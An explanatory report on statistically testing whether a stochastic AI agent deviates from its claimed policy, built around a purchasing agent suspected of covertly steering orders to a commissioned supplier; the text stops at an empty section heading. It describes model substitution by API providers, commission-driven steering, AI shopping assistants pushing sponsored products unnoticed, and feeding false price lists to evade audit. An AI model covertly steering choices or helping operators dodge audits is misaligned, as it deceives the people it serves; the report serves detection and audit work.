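# Evidence for accusing a stochastic AI agent of deviating from its claimed policy

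## What is a claimed policy, and what counts as deviating from it?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching a database, sending an email or placing an order. Most recent agents run on a language model, which writes its reply one fragment of text (a token) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called *sampling*. Because of sampling, two runs of the same agent on the same input can end in different actions even when nothing has gone wrong.

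Sampling makes promises about an agent harder to check. A software firm may promise that its purchasing agent favours no supplier, or a cloud provider that it serves the exact model the customer pays for. If an auditor later finds an odd purchase in the records, the cause could be a broken promise or chance. The auditor needs statistics to tell these apart, and also has to weigh the harm of a wrong accusation when deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to accuse somebody.

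### Histories, actions and policies

A *history* is everything the agent can base its next choice on: its instructions, the messages and tool results so far, and its own earlier actions. An *action* is whatever it does next, described at the level of detail the auditor cares about, which might be the full text of an order or just the supplier's name. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each history, a probability for every action the agent could take next. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) defines an agent's behaviour this way without specifying what kind of program produces the probabilities. A deterministic agent is a special case in which, for each history, one action has probability 1 (Albrecht and Stone, 2018, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*).

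Language models fit the definition. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as a probability distribution over texts, given a prompt and a set of decoding parameters. The best known parameter, temperature, controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. Raising the temperature changes the policy even if the model stays the same. So does adding a line to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the operator puts before every conversation.

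Real agents vary between runs even while following one policy. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models, since superseded, ten times each on 19 office-type tasks. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1, but the values they passed to those tools agreed less well, at 0.69. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, gave two small open models identical patient records five times. At temperature 0.7, the larger model placed orders in 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs in every one. In 28 of those tasks, the runs disagreed about a coded value, a dose or the substance to measure. Small compressed models may be unusually erratic, so these rates do not carry over to stronger systems. Because the model and settings stayed fixed throughout, none of this variation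 counts as deviation, although a policy that leaves the dose to chance is a bad one.

### Three policies and the gap between them

Suppose a firm sells an ordering assistant to small offices. Its documentation specifies an open model, a temperature of 0.7 and a system prompt about price, delivery time and reliability. These make up the *claimed policy*, the policy that the agent or its operator says the agent follows. The documentation doesn't have to list any probabilities, because the model, prompt and settings determine them.

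The *actual policy* is what runs on the firm's servers. It may match the documentation, or the prompt may include an extra line about a preferred partner, or the firm may switch to a cheaper model at busy hours. To check, an auditor can download the same model and run it with the published prompt on her own machine. Her copy is the *reference policy*. It may be slightly inexact, for instance because the firm forgot to document a default setting, and an inexact copy calls for extra caution later.

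A *deviation* is a difference between the actual and the claimed policy in situations the agent meets. If the hidden line about a preferred partner applies only to ship engine orders, and no customer ever places one, there is no deviation to detect and nobody is harmed.

The definition compares probabilities, so an agent can deviate and still, on a given day, do exactly what an honest agent would probably have done. Zhu and colleagues describe a provider who exploits this by sending each request to the claimed model with probability 1 − *q* and to something else with probability *q*. If *q* is small, most responses come from the claimed model, and the customer cannot pick out the others by reading them one at a time.

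Whether an agent has deviated from its claimed policy does not depend on intent. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes an unintended deviation at the AI company Anthropic, where a bug kept the most likely tokens from being sampled. The bug went unnoticed for weeks, and some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back. Conversely, if a firm openly publishes a policy of favouring its owner's cousin, the agent does not deviate when it favours the cousin, even if people object to the policy.

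### Why replaying the log does not settle the matter

Checking a deterministic program is simple in principle. An auditor feeds the inputs from a trustworthy log to a correct copy of the program and compares the copy's outputs with the logged ones. A single mismatch proves that the program did not run as specified. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) built *PeerReview*, an accountability system for networked computers, on this principle and listed determinism among its assumptions.

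If an agent is stochastic, a mismatch between its original decision and a replay proves very little. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, note that an auditor who replays a suspicious trading decision may get a different answer and be unable to tell whether sampling, a new model version or a changed input is responsible. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, measured how often replays differ on synthetic finance tasks. One agent reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but made the same sequence of tool calls on only 26%. Adding replays also makes full agreement less likely, even when the system hasn't changed. In Khatchadourian's example, a system returns one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, so three runs all agree 73% of the time and eight runs only 43% of the time.

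Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely token, does not reliably make its output repeatable. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 such runs of one large model on one input gave 80 different outputs. Computers round when they add, so the order of additions affects the result, and on a busy server that order depends on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some frontier models may not accept a temperature setting at all. And if customers use an agent at temperature 0.7, even a perfect replay at zero tests a different policy from the one they use.

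*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes another way to make replay exact, in which the system stores every model response and reads it back during a replay instead of querying the model again. This helps establish what happened, but not whether the stored response came from the claimed policy, because the replay takes the response as given. Operators could also restore something close to exact checking by committing to their random numbers, but only where they have agreed to do so beforehand.

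Because the claimed policy might have produced many different actions, the auditor has to ask how probable it made the ones she observed, rather than whether it would have produced them.

### What the auditor can see

The answer depends on her access, and the best case is being able to compute the *claimed probability of each action*. With an open model, she can run her own copy on the history and the action taken, and read off the probability. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy give a small example with three possible actions at each of five moments. The observed agent took actions 2, 1, 3, 3 and 2, to which the hypothesised policy had given probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Most of the methods that follow start from a list like this. The policy gave action 1 zero probability at the fourth moment, so taking that action then would have ruled out the hypothesis. But every action the agent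 took was possible under the policy, so the observer cannot reject the hypothesis outright, as *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) observes about this kind of table.

Sometimes the auditor can run a reference copy but cannot look inside it. She can then only *draw samples* and estimate each action's probability from how often it appears. If the claimed policy picks a certain supplier 2% of the time, a thousand runs on the same order will pick it about 20 times, give or take four or five. Estimating the probability of a rarer action takes more runs. When the action is a long text, exact repeats are too rare for counting to work, so the auditor has to compare some summary of the texts instead.

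In the case with the least evidence, she sees *only the suspect's outputs*, because the model is proprietary and she cannot get a copy. Unless the operator has stated its claim in numbers, she can do little more than compare the agent with itself, for example before and after a certain date. Such a comparison may be convincing evidence that the agent's behaviour changed, but not that the claimed policy forbids the change, because the agent's orders may have changed too.

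None of this gives her the actual policy's probabilities. If she could read and trust them, she could compare the two policies directly, without a test.

### The vocabulary of tests

The *null hypothesis* here is always that the agent follows its claimed policy. A *rival hypothesis* is that the agent deviates from it in some particular way. A test is a rule, fixed before anyone looks at the data, that determines which records will lead to an accusation.

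Many tests use a *p-value*, the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy reject a hypothesis about an agent when its p-value falls below a chosen threshold, the significance level. A p-value of 0.01 means that an honest agent would produce a result at least this extreme 1% of the time, not that the agent has a 1% chance of being honest. Calculating the chance that the agent is honest also requires knowing how common deviation is.

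A test can make two kinds of error. The *false-accusation rate*, α (alpha), is the probability that it accuses an agent that follows its claimed policy. The *missed-deviation rate*, β (beta), is the probability that it fails to accuse an agent that deviates in a specified way. *Power* is 1 − β, the probability of catching that deviation. (Zhu and colleagues use β for power itself.) Either error is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored; for example, a test that never accuses any agent has a false-accusation rate of zero but also has zero power.

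*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test by the company TokenRhythm Technologies for detecting providers that quietly answer some requests with a cheaper model. The auditor sees only the returned text but can run the claimed model herself. Across 26 services that the company classed as honest, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. The company then simulated cheats who swapped the model on about a tenth of 200 requests. The test's power, meaning the share of these simulated cheats it caught, ranged from 0.33 to 1.00 in the four main set-ups. It was 0.00 in one further case, where the substitute was an older release of the same model. The false-accusation rate depends on the test and the honest agents it may be used on. Power also depends on what the cheat is doing, so a claim that a test "detects deviation" is incomplete unless it specifies the deviation.

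### Suspicion and accusation

The response to a test result that counts against an agent also varies. A *suspicion* is a provisional verdict that the auditor can withdraw. It is meant to prompt further checks, such as examining more orders, inspecting the configuration, or questioning the operator. An *accusation* is a lasting verdict that she presents to others with evidence. PeerReview similarly distinguishes suspected nodes, which can clear themselves by responding, from exposed nodes, against which there is proof.

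There is no reason to tolerate mistaken accusations as often as mistaken suspicions, because an operator might lose its customers over a mistaken accusation but only spend an afternoon searching through records over a mistaken suspicion. Deviation does not imply intent, so an accusation of deviation is not an accusation of fraud. A record of purchases can be evidence of what the agent's probabilities were, but to show that someone was paid to change them, the auditor would need other evidence, such as a contract or a bank transfer.

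### A purchasing agent and supplier X

The rest of this report uses one example, in which a company lets an agent buy its packaging materials from a list of approved suppliers. The agent's operator states that the agent chooses supplier X for 2% of comparable orders, meaning orders with similar goods, quantities and deadlines that X is able to deliver. The operator also states that the choices are independent, so picking X on Monday makes the agent neither more nor less likely to pick it on Tuesday. A real agent with a memory might well violate independence, but assuming it simplifies the arithmetic. The auditor therefore knows the claimed probability of choosing X, even if she cannot see the model.

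The auditor has heard that X pays the operator a hidden commission, and she suspects that the true rate is 5%. Such steering is plausible. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) simulated a travel agency whose language model was told it was selling for commission. Compared with neutral descriptions, the model's messages raised a simulated traveller's acceptance rate by 7.7 percentage points in one set-up and 3.5 points in another. Liu also summarises experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose among e-books, a fifth of which were randomly selected to be sponsored. Participants chose sponsored titles 61.2% of the time with an AI shopping assistant, against 22.4% with ordinary search, and most did not notice the steering.

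The deviation at supplier X is subtler. To raise the rate at which the agent chooses X from 2% to 5%, the operator can send a fraction *q* of orders straight to X and leave the rest to the claimed policy. Solving 0.02(1 − *q*) + *q* = 0.05 gives *q* ≈ 0.031, or about three orders in every 100. The null hypothesis is a rate of 2%, and the alternative is a rate of 5%. For each comparable order, the auditor learns only whether the agent chose X, and at either rate the agent nearly always chooses another supplier.

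## Why can one improbable action not prove deviation?

Suppose the first order the auditor examines went to supplier X, a choice with a probability of only 2% under the claimed policy. This does not prove that the agent deviated, because almost any detailed record of behaviour is improbable, whether or not the agent is honest. If an agent makes 100 choices between two options, each with probability 1/2, every possible record of those choices has probability 2^-100, or about one in 10^30, and one of these records has to occur. An auditor who treated such a low probability as proof of deviation would accuse every agent that made 100 such choices.

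The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, gives the example of a roulette wheel on which double zero has probability 1/38. If 3,800 spins produce 100 double zeros, the expected number, that particular sequence still has a probability of only about 10^-201. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so even a theory that predicts each spin well gives a tiny probability to the whole series. A stricter cut-off doesn't help. Sober discusses the biologist Richard Dawkins's proposal to reject any theory of life's origin that makes it less probable than one in 100 billion billion, but a good theory of roulette fails that standard after a few hundred spins.

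To interpret the purchase, the auditor has to compare its probability under the claimed policy with its probability under the deviation she suspects. The claimed policy chooses X 2% of the time, and an agent deviating as she suspects chooses it 5% of the time, so the purchase favours her suspicion by a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.02 = 2.5. This is weak evidence, although many such ratios can combine into stronger evidence, as the next section explains.

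The same purchase would count in the agent's favour if the auditor were comparing the claimed policy with a different hypothesis. Sober borrows an example from the statistician Richard Royall, in which someone draws a white ball from an urn that supposedly contains 2% white balls. If the only alternative is that the urn contains 0.0001% white balls, the draw favours the 2% hypothesis by 20,000 to 1. Similarly, if the auditor had heard that a competitor was paying the operator to avoid X, and suspected that the true rate was 0.1%, a purchase from X would favour the claimed policy by 20 to 1.

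### Fisher's disjunction

The tempting inference has a respectable ancestor. The statistician R. A. Fisher argued that when a hypothesis makes an observation very improbable, either a rare chance has occurred or the hypothesis is false. Applied to supplier X, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the agent follows its claimed policy, it chooses X with probability 2%.
2. The agent chose X.
3. So either something improbable happened, or the agent does not follow its claimed policy.
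4. Improbable things normally do not happen.
5. So the agent probably does not follow its claimed policy.

The disjunction in step 3 is true, as Sober accepts, but he objects to treating it as evidence against the hypothesis. The disjunction would be just as true if the agent had chosen any other supplier with a 2% share.

Step 4 does the real work, and Baldi, Corsi and Hosni (2024), in *A Logical Framework for Data-Driven Reasoning*, point out that Fisher's argument depends on it. They also discuss a standard counterexample. A US citizen is most probably not a member of Congress, and Harold is a member of Congress, so Harold is probably not a US citizen. The premises are true and the conclusion is absurd, since only citizens can sit in Congress. Baldi and colleagues think that a sensible reasoner would conclude only that Harold is not a typical citizen. The argument looks convincing because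 it resembles a valid one: if a hypothesis rules something out and it happens anyway, the hypothesis is false. Replacing "rules out" with "makes improbable" destroys the validity. (It also invites the mistake, already noted for p-values, of reading a small probability as the chance that the agent is honest.)

In *Theories of testing* (2016), the online edition of a chapter from the 1960s, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposes rejecting a hypothesis only if some rival is much better supported, as measured by the likelihood ratio. The ratio required depends on how stringent the test is meant to be. Sober likewise holds that an observation can favour one hypothesis over another but cannot count against a hypothesis considered alone, unless the observation is impossible under that hypothesis.

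Comparing rival hypotheses can also mislead. Royall imagines turning over the top card of a shuffled deck and finding the ace of diamonds. This result is certain if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds, so it favors that hypothesis over a normal deck by a factor of 52. Any other card would equally favor a deck made up entirely of that card, so some trick deck always has more support than a normal one. Royall accepts this and replies that strong evidence for a hypothesis need not convince anyone that it is true. The philosopher Deborah Mayo regards the example as a reason to abandon this account of evidence in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014).

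The auditor would make the same mistake if she saw one purchase from X and then adopted the rival "the agent always chooses X", which gives a ratio of 1/0.02 = 50. She could have found a rival with the same ratio for any supplier with a 2% share. If she chooses the 5% rival before looking, a purchase from X gives a ratio of only 2.5, and every purchase from another supplier counts slightly in the agent's favour, with a ratio of 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97.

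### Cournot's principle and sets declared in advance

We can repair Fisher's argument by restricting step 4 to events chosen in advance. *Cournot's principle* is that a very improbable event chosen in advance will not happen. Shafer (2007), in *Game-Theoretic Probability and Defensive Forecasting*, recounts the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot's example of a heavy cone balanced on its tip, which is mathematically possible but nobody expects to see.

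Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, distinguish two forms of the principle. The weak form is that improbable events happen very rarely over many trials. Only the strong form, which concerns a single trial, justifies rejecting a hypothesis after one observation.

Critics reply that improbable events still happen, and the nineteenth-century philosopher Johannes von Kries thought it a plain mistake to treat them as impossible. Many critics today cite lotteries. One old French lottery drew five numbers out of 90, which allows 43,949,268 combinations, so every draw produced a very improbable result. Shafer (2024), in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, answers that people should make only a few simple predictions, in advance, and that nobody can make millions of them. The French government ignored the possibility that a player would guess all five numbers, even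 though it knew that some five numbers would win.

An auditor can use the principle without treating improbable actions as impossible. She chooses a set of actions before seeing what the agent does, checks that their total probability under the claimed policy is at most α, and accuses the agent if its action falls in the set. The probability of accusing an honest agent is then at most α. Jacob Bernoulli, who stated an early version of the principle in 1713, wanted magistrates to decide whether 99% certainty was enough or 99.9% was required. The choice of α still depends more on the consequences of error than on mathematics.

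Suppose an informant tells the auditor that the agent will order exactly 730 rolls of tape from X on Thursday. The claimed policy gives this order a probability of 1 in 10,000. The auditor writes the prediction down on Monday, and on Thursday it comes true. She can accuse the agent based on this single action, with a false-accusation rate of 0.01%. If the rival hypothesis, the informant's story, gives the order a probability of one half, the likelihood ratio is 5,000 in its favor.

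Without the informant, the auditor opens Thursday's log, finds an order for 730 rolls from X, calculates the same 1 in 10,000, and chooses her set to contain that order. If the agent had ordered 412 boxes from someone else, she could have chosen a set containing that order instead. Her set always contains whatever the agent did, so she accuses an honest agent with probability 1. The probability of 1 in 10,000 is correct for each set she might have chosen, but it is not her false-accusation rate, which depends on what she would have done with all the orders the agent did not place.

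Gurevich and Passmore (2011) note in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* that writing predictions down early does not help if there are too many of them. If the agent divides its orders equally among 50 suppliers and the auditor records a separate suspicion about each, every order fulfills one of her predictions, even though each had only a 2% chance. To keep her overall rate of false accusations at α, she has to count the total probability of all the outcomes that would lead her to accuse.

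Declaring a set in advance limits false accusations, but doesn't guarantee that an accusation rests on good evidence. Suppose the auditor announces that she will accuse the agent if its next comparable order goes to X. Her false-accusation rate would be 2% and her power 5%, so any accusation would still rest on a likelihood ratio of only 2.5. In *Statistical tests* (2016), another chapter of the same book, Hacking warns that a good strategy for testing many hypotheses may occasionally reject one against which there is little evidence. If the true rate for deviating agents were 0.1%, her rule would be 20 times as likely to accuse an honest agent as a deviating one. The objection from Royall and Sober therefore still applies to the choice of set. The auditor should declare one that the suspected deviation makes much more probable than the claimed policy does.

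### Can a set chosen afterwards ever count?

Sometimes people notice a suspicious event only after it has happened. Gurevich and Passmore imagine that the wife of a state lottery's president wins the main prize with three tickets out of more than ten million. Her husband argues that somebody had to win, and that a stranger with three tickets would have been just as unlikely to win. This is a fair answer to someone who finds the winning number improbable, but not to someone who worries that the organisers will rig the draw for their families, because that person could have named the event without knowing the result.

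Gurevich and Passmore therefore loosen Cournot's principle. Their version requires the event to be specified *independently* of the outcome, which can be done even afterwards if the event's description is simple enough. They cite Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk in New Jersey whose drawings gave the Democrats the top line on the ballot 40 times out of 41. In a fair draw between two parties, the probability that the clerk's own party wins at least 40 times out of 41 is 42/2^41, or about one in 50 billion. Any particular jumbled sequence of 41 results is even less probable, at 2^-41, but nobody worried about Caputo's honesty would have picked out one such sequence beforehand. In 1985, the state's Supreme Court suggested changes to the procedure, but Caputo was not punished.

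Deciding what counts as simple is difficult. Gurevich and Passmore point out that the phrase "all tosses but the last one came up heads" has 41 characters, as many as the list of tosses it describes. They try to measure simplicity with a formal language suited to each case. It is easier for an auditor to form a suspicion from the old record and test it on new orders. In the running example, she heard about the commission before she counted any purchases, so X was a legitimate target from the start. If she had first noticed that X was doing well and then looked for a motive, she would need new orders to test her suspicion.

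### When the claimed policy rules an action out

The auditor needs neither a prediction nor a rival if the action had *zero* probability under the claimed policy. One occurrence then refutes the claim. She doesn't have to name the action in advance either, because all the zero-probability actions together still have a total probability of zero. (This would fail for a continuous quantity such as an exact length, where every single value has probability zero, but an agent's actions are finite pieces of text.)

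A forbidden action is the obvious case, but it matters what forbids it. If the operator's software blocks every supplier that is not on the approved list, an order to an unlisted supplier is impossible under the claimed policy. A system prompt instruction never to use that supplier may only make the order unlikely. A language model gives each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities with *softmax*, a function that uses exponentials and so never returns exactly zero. As *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) explains, even absurd continuations get some probability.

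Exact zeros come from removing unlikely tokens before sampling. In *top-k sampling*, the program keeps the *k* most likely tokens, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and scales up the probabilities of the kept tokens so that they add up to 1. In *top-p* or *nucleus sampling*, it keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, then sets the others to zero and rescales in the same way. Suppose that five tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. Top-k sampling with *k* = 2 keeps the first two and rescales their probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375. Top-p sampling with *p* = 0.9 keeps the first three, because the first two add up to only 0.80, and rescales the three probabilities to about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16.

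*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling because the many thousands of unlikely tokens together came up often enough to turn the output of GPT-2, an early language model, into gibberish. Top-p keeps a different number of tokens at each step, so the auditor has to work out the cut-off for the exact history in which the token in question appeared.

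If the documentation specifies *p* = 0.9 and the log contains the fourth token from the example, the agent was not following its claimed policy at that step. The purchase may still have been possible under that policy, because the model may be able to name the same supplier in several ways. The purchase has zero probability only if the cut-off removes all of them. The auditor must also be sure that a probability she calculates as zero really is zero, a problem discussed in the section on imperfectly known policies.

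### Surprise, entropy and records that are too predictable

The *surprise* of an action is minus the logarithm of its probability. Base-2 logarithms give surprise in bits, so an action with probability 1/2 has a surprise of one bit. An impossible action has infinite surprise. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding surprises, which makes long records easier to handle. Under the claimed policy, a purchase from X has a surprise of 5.64 bits and a purchase from anyone else has a surprise of 0.03 bits.

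*Entropy* is the average surprise an agent produces by following a policy. For the claimed policy it is 0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 0.14 bits per order, so an honest agent should accumulate about 141 bits over 1,000 orders. The actual total varies with the number of purchases from X, and about 95% of the time it lies between roughly 90 and 190 bits. A record is *typical* if its average surprise per order is close to the entropy. Bernoulli proved the underlying result, which *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (Galvan, 2024) restates: in a long enough series of independent trials, the sequences in which an event's frequency is close to its probability have a total probability close to 1. Each of these sequences is very improbable, but there are very many of them.

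| Record of 1,000 comparable orders | Surprise under the claimed policy |
|---|---|
| No order goes to X | 29 bits |
| 20 orders go to X, at irregular intervals | 141 bits |
| Every 50th order goes to X | 141 bits |
| 50 orders go to X | 310 bits |

The record with no purchases from X is the most probable single record, but it is still suspicious. An honest agent produces it about once in 600 million attempts, because only one record has no purchases from X, while an enormous number have about 20. An auditor who looked only for high surprise would miss an operator that had quietly dropped X from the list.

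Language models can be too predictable in the same way. Holtzman and colleagues found that methods that search for the most probable text produced passages that were repetitive and more probable under the model than human-written text. An operator who claims a temperature of 0.7 but runs the model at zero would also tend to leave a record with too little surprise. If the auditor can compute the claimed probabilities, she can check for this by comparing the surprise of each token with the entropy at that step.

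A normal amount of surprise does not prove that an agent followed its policy either. In the table, the record in which every 50th order goes to X has exactly as much surprise as an irregular one with 20 purchases, but it looks as if a timer produced it, which casts doubt on the operator's claim that the choices are independent. With 100 fair binary choices, the total surprise is always exactly 100 bits, even if the agent picks the first option every time. That last record is strong evidence of deviation because an agent built always to pick the first option would produce it with probability 1, while an honest agent would produce it with probability 2^-100.

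## How does evidence build up over many actions?

To combine the evidence from a whole log, the auditor multiplies the likelihood ratios of the individual orders, which are 2.5 for a purchase from supplier X and 0.95/0.98 for a purchase from anyone else. If 50 of 1,000 orders went to X, the product is 2.5^50 × (0.95/0.98)^950, or about 12 million to one in favour of deviation. If only 20 went to X, the result is about 190,000 to one in favour of the claimed policy. The auditor can do this calculation only if both policies are specified fully enough to give a probability for every action in the log.

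### The likelihood ratio of a log

Multiplying is easy to justify when the agent's choices are independent, as the operator says they are here, but it also works for agents with a memory. A log alternates between the agent's observations (a request, a price list, a supplier's reply) and its actions. The probability of the log is the product of the probabilities of all these entries, each conditional on everything before it. The policy gives the probabilities of the actions. The probabilities of the observations are usually unknown. For example, nobody knows how likely X was to raise its prices in March.

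Fortunately, the auditor doesn't need them. A supplier's reply depends on what the agent ordered, not on how probable that order was, so the world's factors are the same under both policies and cancel when she divides one probability by the other. For each action, she is left with

ratio = (probability under the rival policy, given the history) / (probability under the claimed policy, given the history),

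and the likelihood ratio of the log is the product of these. *Policy Improvement for POMDPs Using Normalized Importance Sampling* (2013) carries out this cancellation explicitly, splitting the probability of a history into a part due to the world and a part due to the agent. The purpose there is different. Researchers who train agents by reward use the ratio to estimate how well one policy would do from data gathered with another, as *Learning from Scarce Experience* and the textbook treatment in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describe.

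The auditor has to calculate each probability given the history, because the claimed policy may depend on earlier actions. Suppose the operator had claimed that the agent chooses X for 2% of orders, but for 10% of those that directly follow a purchase from X, because the goods can then share a delivery. The rival policy still chooses X for 5% of all orders, whatever came before. A first purchase from X contributes a ratio of 2.5, but a second one straight after it contributes 0.05/0.10 = 0.5, so the pair gives only 1.25. An auditor who ignored this dependence would get 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 and overstate the evidence fivefold.

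She can leave orders out of the product as long as her reason was available before the agent chose. For example, she can skip every Friday's orders, but she can't skip orders because they went to someone else.

An operator who takes a commission might also leave the policy unchanged and give the agent false price lists that make X look cheap. The ratio would then look ordinary, because the agent is following its claimed policy given the history it received. The auditor has to check the prices separately.

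### The best test for a fixed number of orders

Suppose the auditor decides in advance how many orders to examine. She must then choose which possible records will lead to an accusation. By the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, the most powerful test with a false-accusation rate of at most α accuses when the likelihood ratio is above a cut-off, which she sets so that the rate equals α.

The auditor must choose which possible records would lead her to accuse the agent. Their total probability under the claimed policy can be at most α, and she wants their total probability under the rival policy to be as high as possible. She should therefore choose the records with the highest likelihood ratio, which is a record's probability under the rival policy divided by its probability under the claimed policy.

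Neyman and Pearson (1933) prove this in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Suppose another set of records has the same total probability under the claimed policy as the auditor's set. After removing the records that the two sets share, what remains of each still has the same total probability under that policy. But every remaining record in the auditor's set has a ratio at or above the cut-off, and every remaining record in the other set has a ratio at or below it. The auditor's set therefore has at least as high a total probability under the alternative policy.

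Records come in whole units, so a test can't always match the permitted rate of false accusations, α, exactly. Dudley (2003), in *Decision Theory and Testing Simple Hypotheses*, gives an example with three possible results. Their probabilities are 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15 under the first hypothesis and 0.008, 0.002 and 0.99 under the second. With α at 5%, a test that isn't randomised can reject the first hypothesis only when the second result appears, which gives a power of 0.2%. A test that rejects it a third of the time when the third result appears also has an α of 5%, but a power of 33%. Dudley adds that experimenters very rarely use such randomised tests. An auditor would find an accusation decided at random even harder to defend, but she can usually avoid the problem by collecting more data.

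For supplier X, suppose the auditor sets α to 0.001 and β to 0.05, so that it accuses at most one in 1,000 honest agents and misses at most one in 20 agents that choose X 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio always rises with the number of purchases from X, so the best test counts them. The smallest number of orders that meets both targets is 763, and the auditor accuses the agent if 29 or more went to X. An honest agent would buy from X about 15 times in 763 orders and has a 0.098% chance of reaching 29. A deviating agent would buy from X about 38 times and has a 4.96% chance of falling short of 29.

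Even the best fixed test can accuse on much weaker evidence than its false-accusation rate suggests. A record with exactly 29 purchases is enough for an accusation, but its likelihood ratio is only about 43. Neyman and Pearson doubted that any test based on probability could provide valuable evidence about one particular hypothesis. They offered their tests as rules of behaviour that would not be wrong too often in the long run, which is less reassuring to an operator whose agent is accused on this one record.

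### Testing after every order

An auditor with a fixed test has to wait for all 763 orders even if the first 200 leave little doubt. The statistician Abraham Wald removed this requirement with the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), which Wald (1945) set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. It works as follows:

1. Before looking at any orders, the auditor chooses α and β and calculates two limits. The upper limit is ln((1 − β)/α) = ln 950 ≈ 6.86. The lower limit is ln(β/(1 − α)) ≈ ln 0.05 ≈ −2.99.
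2. She starts a running total at zero, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.
3. After each order, she adds the logarithm of its ratio. A purchase from X adds ln 2.5 ≈ 0.916. Any other purchase multiplies the ratio by about 0.969, so it subtracts about 0.031.
4. If the total is at or above the upper limit, she stops and accuses the agent. If it is at or below the lower limit, she stops and clears it. Otherwise, she examines the next order.

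About 29 purchases from other suppliers cancel one purchase from X, so the total tends to rise only if X's share is above 3.3%, which is between the two rates she is comparing.

Eight purchases from X in a row at the start would lead to an accusation, because 2.5^8 is about 1,526, well over 950, while seven in a row give only 610. At the other extreme, 97 orders in a row without X would clear the agent. Most logs fall between these extremes, and the auditor can translate the limits into counts:

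| Comparable orders so far | Clear the agent if X has | Accuse the agent if X has | Average for an honest agent | Average for a deviating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 11 or more | 2 | 5 |
| 200 | 3 or fewer | 14 or more | 4 | 10 |
| 400 | 9 or fewer | 21 or more | 8 | 20 |
| 800 | 23 or fewer | 34 or more | 16 | 40 |

After 763 orders, an accusation under the SPRT would require 33 purchases from X, four more than under the fixed test, because the SPRT allows an accusation only when the likelihood ratio is at least 950.

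### Why the limits give roughly the right error rates

Every log that ends in an accusation has a likelihood ratio of at least 950, so it is at least 950 times as probable under the rival policy as under the claimed one. Summing the probabilities of these logs shows that a deviating agent is at least 950 times as likely to be accused as an honest one. A deviating agent's probability of being accused cannot exceed 1, so an honest agent's cannot exceed 1/950. The same argument, applied to the logs that end in clearance, shows that the test clears a deviating agent at most 0.05005 times as often as an honest one.

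If the ratio always landed exactly on a limit, these inequalities would be equations, and solving them would give an α of exactly 0.001 and a β of exactly 0.05. Wald's formulas for the limits come from these equations. The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) give an example in which each observation either doubles or halves the ratio, so it lands exactly on the limits of 32 and 1/32, and each error rate is exactly 1/33.

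Usually the ratio jumps past the limit, which statisticians call *overshoot*. The order that triggers an accusation is always a purchase from supplier X, and it can raise the ratio from just under 950 to just under 2,375. A bound in the lecture notes for this situation puts the actual false-accusation rate between 0.04% and 0.1%. Overshoot at the lower limit hardly matters, because each step down is only 3%.

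Overshoot at the upper limit makes false accusations less likely, but Wald's formulas still do not strictly guarantee either error rate, as Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*. The formulas guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than α + β and that the false-accusation rate is at most α/(1 − β). Here that bound is 0.105%, barely above the intended 0.1%. An auditor who wants a firm guarantee can use limits of 1/α = 1,000 and β = 0.05 on the ratio itself. At supplier X, this lengthens the average test of a deviating agent by only about three orders.

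Fischer and Ramdas also recover some of the evidence lost when the ratio overshoots the limit. Suppose the limit is 1,000 and the ratio has reached 600. A purchase from X would raise it to 1,500. Their method caps the increase at 1,000 and uses the excess to reduce the penalty for other purchases, while keeping the average factor for an honest agent at 1. If the auditor uses the version of the test that never clears anyone, a purchase from another supplier would then lower the ratio by 1.4% instead of 3.1%. In their simulations of that version with normally distributed data, the change reduced the number of observations needed by between 3.4% and 11.8%.

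The argument about error rates uses only the probabilities of whole logs, so the actions don't need to be independent. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* notes that the error bounds still hold when observations depend on one another, but the usual formulas for the length of the test do not.

### How long the test takes

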